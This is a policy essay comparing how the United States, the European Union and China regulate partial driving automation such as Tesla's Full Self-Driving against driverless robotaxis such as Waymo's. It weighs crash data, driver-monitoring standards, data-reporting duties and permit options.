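Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. The car was using its highway assistance system at 116 km/h (72 mph). It had warned the driver about distraction and, about eight minutes before the crash, about having hands off the wheel. Then it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. One second later, the driver took over, steering and braking. The car hit the barrier at around 60 mph, between two and four seconds after the obstacle warning. A full emergency stop from 72 mph takes nearly 200 feet, which a car covers in almost two seconds at that speed, and reaction time adds to the distance. An alert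 driver might have avoided the worst of the crash, but the warning came too late for drivers to rely on it. Xiaomi also disclosed that the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

Carmakers in China already needed the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to list a model before they could sell it. The ministry had also tightened its rules on software updates in February 2025, a month before the crash. On April 16 it summoned nearly 60 industry representatives and, according to a transcript seen by Reuters, told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertising. Makers could no longer test and improve driver assistance through remote updates to customers' cars without approval. Tesla had done this in America with Full Self-Driving Beta, and California let it continue.

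Several companies, including Xiaomi, soon renamed their systems. That September, Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software fix. China's market regulator found that the cars' highway driver-assistance system might not adequately recognize, warn of or handle some extreme situations.

In the same month, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance," its term for Level 2. The draft covers systems that keep to one lane, systems that can change lanes and systems that follow a navigation route. It requires track tests, drives on public roads and a review of the maker's documents. Cars would have to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and record data on how the system was used. The draft proposed a start date of January 1, 2027, though details may change in the final text.

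Tesla began releasing its supervised software to some cars in China on December 4, 2026, after regulatory delays, Claims Journal reported.

### Three approaches compared

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sale | None; makers certify their own cars, and no standard covers Level 2 | An authority tests and approves each type | The ministry must list each model; the draft standard adds tests for Level 2 |
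| Driver monitoring | No requirement | Hands and gaze under Regulation 171, hands only under Regulation 79; distraction warnings in all new cars | Hands and gaze, under the draft standard |
| Data duties | Reports of certain crashes; no mileage | Crash notices and yearly reports with mileage under Regulation 171; recorders in all new cars | Approval of software updates; data recording under the draft standard |
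| Naming rules | No specific federal rule; California acted against Tesla | Makers' materials must not mislead about capabilities or automation level | No "autonomous" or "smart driving" in advertising |

European rules are not always stricter in practice. RDW approved a system called Full Self-Driving even though Regulation 171 already barred misleading descriptions, and Tesla changed the name only after pressure from other countries. Ford's BlueCruise also passed a European review, and ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate how the system performs there.

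No published study seems to link stricter rules for driver assistance to fewer crashes. The United States has more than twice as many road deaths per capita as the EU, but that gap is older than partial automation and has much to do with how far and how fast people drive. China's standard is too new to have had any effect.

Tesla's history may offer the best chance of an answer. For years it sold much the same cars on both continents, but Autopilot was under tighter limits in Europe. Comparing crash rates would require mileage and crash records by country, which Tesla does not publish in enough detail. European authorities will now receive some of these figures every year under Regulation 171, and could release them in a form that protects manufacturers' trade secrets.

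## Is the lighter treatment justified?

In parts of the United States, a company that tests a self-driving car with an employee at the wheel faces stricter rules than a company that sells partial automation to millions of people. History, politics and public opinion explain much of the difference but do not justify it. The best justification is that a licensed driver remains in charge of an assisted car, which is a good argument for simple systems but a poor one for the most capable.

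### How the difference came about

Partial automation does part of the driver's job, so it was not clearly the responsibility of either NHTSA, which regulates vehicles, or the states, which license drivers. Most states wrote their self-driving laws with driverless cars in mind.

Driver assistance also arrived one feature at a time. Cruise control began to adapt to traffic, carmakers added lane centering, and later systems changed lanes and stopped for red lights. No single step looked big enough to need a new law, whereas a car with an empty driver's seat was obviously something new. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the driver became a supervisor "through market deployment rather than legal, ethical, or design deliberation."

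Koopman notes that when an assisted car crashes, people often presume the human supervisor is responsible, even if the automation was steering. A crash attributed to driver error puts little pressure on regulators to write a rule.

Carmakers have also resisted regulation. Brooks, who heads the Center for Auto Safety, told Congress in January 2026 that the industry was still pushing to delay the emergency-braking requirement. Such requests often succeed. In April, for example, NHTSA responded to manufacturers' petitions by giving them until September 2028 to fit new seat-belt reminders, one to two years longer than planned, according to Covington. But lobbying better explains why there are few rules overall than why the two kinds of car are treated differently, because self-driving companies lobby too. In the first half of 2026, NHTSA made four proposals to relax standards for cars without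 manual controls.

Public alarm probably explains more of the gap. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco, were enough to shut down both companies' programs. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. He also warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video," as quoted in Smart Cities Dive.

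The alarm has some basis, because cars that share software can repeat one another's mistakes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026. But Teslas share software too, and NHTSA traced several red-light violations to one intersection in Maryland.

### The case for lighter rules

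A licensed driver is a safeguard. Drivers routinely correct these systems, and the studies of Nissan, BMW and General Motors cars did not find that partial automation led to more crashes.

Drivers become a weaker safeguard as the system gets better. Koopman doubts that anyone whose car has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row will react in time when it drives through the next one. He also distinguishes limits that drivers can understand from those they cannot. Owners know to brake if their car never stops for traffic lights, but they may never work out that it recognizes vertical lights and not horizontal ones.

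NTSB chair Homendy said in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that she often uses the adaptive cruise control in her own car but leaves lane centering off because "I will get distracted."

The presence of a driver also cannot explain why California regulates supervised tests more strictly than driver assistance, because a test car has a licensed driver too, and the company must train that person. If having a watchful human justifies lighter rules, it justifies them at least as much for tests.

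Another argument for lighter treatment is that makers can improve or recall a feature after sale, as Tesla did with Autopilot, but robotaxi companies can update their cars too. The difference is who can insist on a fix. When Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier correction, California barred them from freeways until the company shows that they respond safely. By contrast, Tesla owners have gone on using the system while NHTSA examines whether the Autopilot recall worked.

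Opponents of new rules also warn that a standard can lock in a poor design. Covington, a law firm that serves the industry, wrote in June of a chance to shape rules that "deliver safety value without stifling innovation." Experience gives the opponents' warning some support. When NHTSA asked in January which of its standards were obsolete, it received nearly 40 comments naming candidates, including rules on manual controls that make no sense for driverless cars. If the agency had written a driver-monitoring standard in 2016, it might have specified steering-wheel sensors, which drivers fool with a weight.

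Consumer Reports' *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* replies that federal standards set "performance requirements, not design mandates." The emergency-braking standard, for example, specifies the speeds from which a car must stop and lets the maker choose the sensors. A monitoring standard could require an alert when the driver looks at a phone held above the wheel, without mentioning cameras. Performance rules can still become outdated, as Europe's old limits on lane centering did, but that risk is a better argument for reviewing rules regularly than for having none.

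The remaining argument is that tests expose people to unproven systems without their consent, so governments should supervise the tests. This is a sound reason to regulate tests, but it applies to driver assistance too. Brooks told Congress that anyone who shares the road with a Level 2 car lacking proper safeguards is "effectively a human test subject." That slightly overstates the problem, because nobody consents individually to any car on the road. But people accept ordinary cars partly because elected governments set standards for them, and Level 2 has no such standard.

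Self-driving systems are also probably no longer the less proven of the two. In *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, Kidd (2024) wrote for the IIHS that nobody knew whether partial automation or driverless fleets were safe. In 2026 Kidd and two colleagues published evidence that Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. No outside study has found a similar safety benefit for partial automation.

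Removing the driver justifies stricter rules, because then nobody in the car can correct a mistake. One such rule is a permit for driverless operation, which California requires separately from its permit for supervised tests.

### The case against

The most obvious objection to the lighter treatment is the number of miles people drive with driver assistance. Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Tesla's North American customers cover that distance on Full Self-Driving in about six weeks, at the 2025 rate of some 190 million miles a month, and Tesla is only one maker. Even if driver assistance were much safer per mile than testing automated cars, it could do more harm in total. Brooks says that Level 2 cars have been involved in significantly more deaths and injuries over the past decade than cars at Levels 3 to 5 combined. We can infer little about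 risk per mile from this, but total harm is a reasonable guide to where a regulator should spend its time.

Owners also lack the preparation that test drivers get. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews by Chu and colleagues with 26 professional safety drivers, who had learned to take over early, steering or braking before the software went wrong, and to rely on tips from coworkers. Most owners have to discover their car's weaknesses alone. Uber's crash and Volvo's test-track experiment showed that training has limits. The larger advantage of a test program may therefore be that an employer can watch its drivers and remove the careless ones.

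Owners can also use the car when they are unfit to supervise it. Koopman describes an apparent trend of people buying advanced Level 2 cars so that they can drive home drunk, some perhaps sincerely believing this is safer. Mukherjee and colleagues recount a happier case, in which a man having a heart attack used Full Self-Driving to travel 13 miles to a veterans' hospital. He was unfit to supervise it, so the car was acting as a self-driving car without having met the requirements for one.

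Safety researchers and some senators have pressed NHTSA on these points for years. Kidd recalls that in 2016 the IIHS warned the agency that drivers would confuse partial automation with more advanced systems, and asked it to limit where partial automation could run. In April 2024 six senators made a similar demand and also called for a ban on marketing that presents driver assistance as self-driving, to "put a stop to the deadly confusion on our roads," according to IoT World Today's *Senators Demand Crackdown on Self-Driving Tech*. In May 2024 Kidd wrote that the IIHS had become a "de facto regulator" through its ratings but could not compel carmakers to act.

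In June 2026 two of the senators, Markey and Blumenthal, called the analysis behind Tesla's safety statistics "weak and misleading," according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026). They argued that exaggerated figures can themselves make drivers over-reliant (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's claims or examined the company's five-second rule for assigning crashes.

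### Waymo's safety record

Waymo calculates that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, or about three instead of 58.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check it because the company publishes its list of crashes and its mileage. It starts from the crash reports it must file with NHTSA and counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the human figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, by a simple calculation, the reduction would be about 74%.

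A separate study by Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS covered 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that people might have reported to the police.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | About 50 million |
| Areas | Five | Four |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

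The percentages are almost identical, although the rates differ more than twofold. Waymo counts even minor alleged injuries and adjusts for unreported crashes, while the IIHS left out trivial incidents and made no such adjustment.

The agreement is weaker for individual cities. For San Francisco, Waymo's figure for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the busy districts its cars serve, whereas the IIHS averages over the whole urbanized area. Adjusting the IIHS figure for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9. Measured against that figure, Waymo's reduction in the city is about 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's weighting is defensible, since dense streets are more dangerous, but the size of the estimated benefit depends on it.

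About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty, which accounts for only part of their lower injury rate. If every car had carried passengers, and people had been injured as often as in the occupied cars, Waymo's rate would still have been about two thirds lower than the human rate, counting crashes of unknown severity as injuries for both groups.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so at their rate Waymo would have had about one in 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet with the human rate would also have none about a third of the time. Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo will have to "go a billion miles" before anyone knows how it compares.

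Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from past miles may not reflect how its cars drive today. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where California intervened. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe," because a sober, attentive person would do better than average too.

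Passengers might prefer a comparison with taxi drivers, which is harder to make. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls the claim simply wrong. Waymo says that no public data cover taxi and ride-hailing drivers well enough for a broad comparison.

None of this evidence transfers to other driverless companies. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and the others release little or none.

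### Why the two records don't line up

Crash counts for driver assistance come from the same federal database as those for driverless cars, but the reporting rules differ. Until June 2025, a company running driverless cars had to report almost any contact, including minor scrapes, while makers of Level 2 cars have had to report only the more serious crashes. Comparing the totals would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

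The database also contains no mileage, and mileage alone would not be enough for a fair comparison. People use driver assistance mostly on freeways, while Waymo's figures cover city streets, and a Level 2 count leaves out every mistake the driver caught.

Crash rates can be roughly compared for one pair of systems, Waymo's and Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Waymo reports that airbags went off in its own cars 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Tesla's application for European approval gives Full Self-Driving a rate of 0.14 to 0.60 off the highway, depending on the type of road, for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint. The supervised Teslas therefore had roughly three to twelve times as many such crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. The Teslas drove all over North America, including in snow, and their measure is slightly broader,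 so the ratio is not a reliable measure of relative safety. Still, it does not support the idea that a system is safer because a person is watching it.

Regulators most need a comparison between supervised testing and supervised driving by customers, but no public data allow it. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that the IIHS thought people might have reported to the police, 25 happened while the company was not running the car driverless. Waymo publishes no mileage for that kind of driving, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

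### What each option would do

| Option | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A standard for driver monitoring | Drivers who look away or use a phone | Cameras in cheaper cars, more alerts, less privacy |
| Common data duties | Crash rates that nobody outside can calculate | Reporting work and some trade secrecy |
| Permits based on what a system does | Prototype self-driving sold as driver assistance | Slow approvals and disputes over the boundary |
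| Limits on roads and speed | Crossing trucks, and stopped vehicles at high speed | Less use of a feature that people paid for |
| Lighter rules for tests | Delay to cars that may be safer | Less power to stop a dangerous operator |

A driver-monitoring standard would address the best-documented failure. In April 2021, senators filed a bill that would have required monitoring and made NHTSA study complacency and foreseeable misuse (Insurance Journal, *Senators File Bill to Mandate Driver Monitoring Systems*, 2021), but the United States still has no such standard. Carmakers that sell in Europe already have to warn distracted drivers there, so they have done much of the engineering. Koopman would go further and have the car drive more cautiously as soon as the driver's attention lapses, and not run at all for a driver who will not watch the road.

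Monitoring would not help a driver who watches the obstacle and waits for the car to brake, and nobody has yet measured how many crashes it prevents. New regulations also face a political barrier, because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each one. On a simple count, the 14 rules that NHTSA trimmed in June 2026 would allow only one new regulation.

A cheaper step would be to include driver monitoring in the federal safety ratings. Homendy complained that a car can earn five stars in the United States with no collision-prevention technology. Carmakers often respond to ratings, but they can ignore them.

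Regulators need better data to judge the other options, though the data would not prevent crashes directly. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage each month by place and type of operation, and to record what was controlling the car immediately before impact. Their proposal is for driverless cars, but most of it would suit Level 2. In 2017, Kidd proposed a simpler measure, a federal list of vehicles with partial automation that researchers could match with crash and insurance records. The IIHS used this approach to show the benefits of emergency braking. The list would cost carmakers little, since they already know what they put in each car.

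Markey's AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January 2026, would write NHTSA's reporting order into law. Brooks says it would cover Level 2, extend to incidents short of a crash, and remove the risk that a future administration revokes the order. Companies would object to losing confidentiality. Kidd found they had redacted the descriptions of more than 80% of crashes involving partial automation.

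Permits based on what a system does would close what Koopman calls the Level 2 loophole. He worries especially about remote supervision, because one person could watch ten cars from an office and the company could still call the system Level 2. He would regulate remotely supervised cars as autonomous vehicles, along with any Level 2 product that is easily confused with a robotaxi.

It is hard to decide which systems should need a permit. A rule covering systems that follow a route through junctions by themselves would be better than one covering systems that stop for red lights, which a maker could avoid by selling a car that drives through them. California's conditions for tests would also be unsuitable for customers, because no company can train and insure millions of owners as if they were employees. A workable permit would apply to the maker, which would have to show that ordinary drivers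 can supervise the product. That could take a long time, since the Dutch authority tested Tesla's system for more than 18 months.

Limiting the roads on which these systems can operate would have prevented some of the worst crashes, including those with crossing trucks. The Stay in Your Lane Act, which Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced in December 2025, would stop the technology from operating outside the conditions it was designed for, according to Markey's office. Koopman agrees that the car should enforce these limits, because a driver cannot know how faded a lane line must be before the camera loses it, or when haze has become fog.

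But a rule that holds makers to their own stated limits rewards those who state broad ones. Tesla's chief executive has claimed that its system can operate "in all conditions." The rule would need an independent check, such as capping the system's speed at one from which the car can stop for a stationary vehicle. For a car that barely met the emergency-braking standard, the cap would be about 62 mph. Traffic on many American freeways is faster, so drivers would have to travel more slowly than surrounding traffic or switch the system off.

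Lighter rules for tests would do nothing to solve the problems of driver assistance. Supporters argue that delay leads to deaths. NetChoice, a trade group, says that driverless technology takes human inattention out of the car "entirely." If Waymo's figures are right, its cars prevent about 310 injury crashes for every 100 million miles they drive in place of average drivers. This argument is serious only for companies with a record like Waymo's.

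Permits do not seem to have held Waymo back much. California has some of the country's strictest rules, yet 55% of the company's driverless miles were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Some federal rules are easy to drop, such as the requirement for a gear display in a car that nobody drives. Dropping the permits would do more harm, because they let California stop a dangerous operator quickly, as it did with Cruise.
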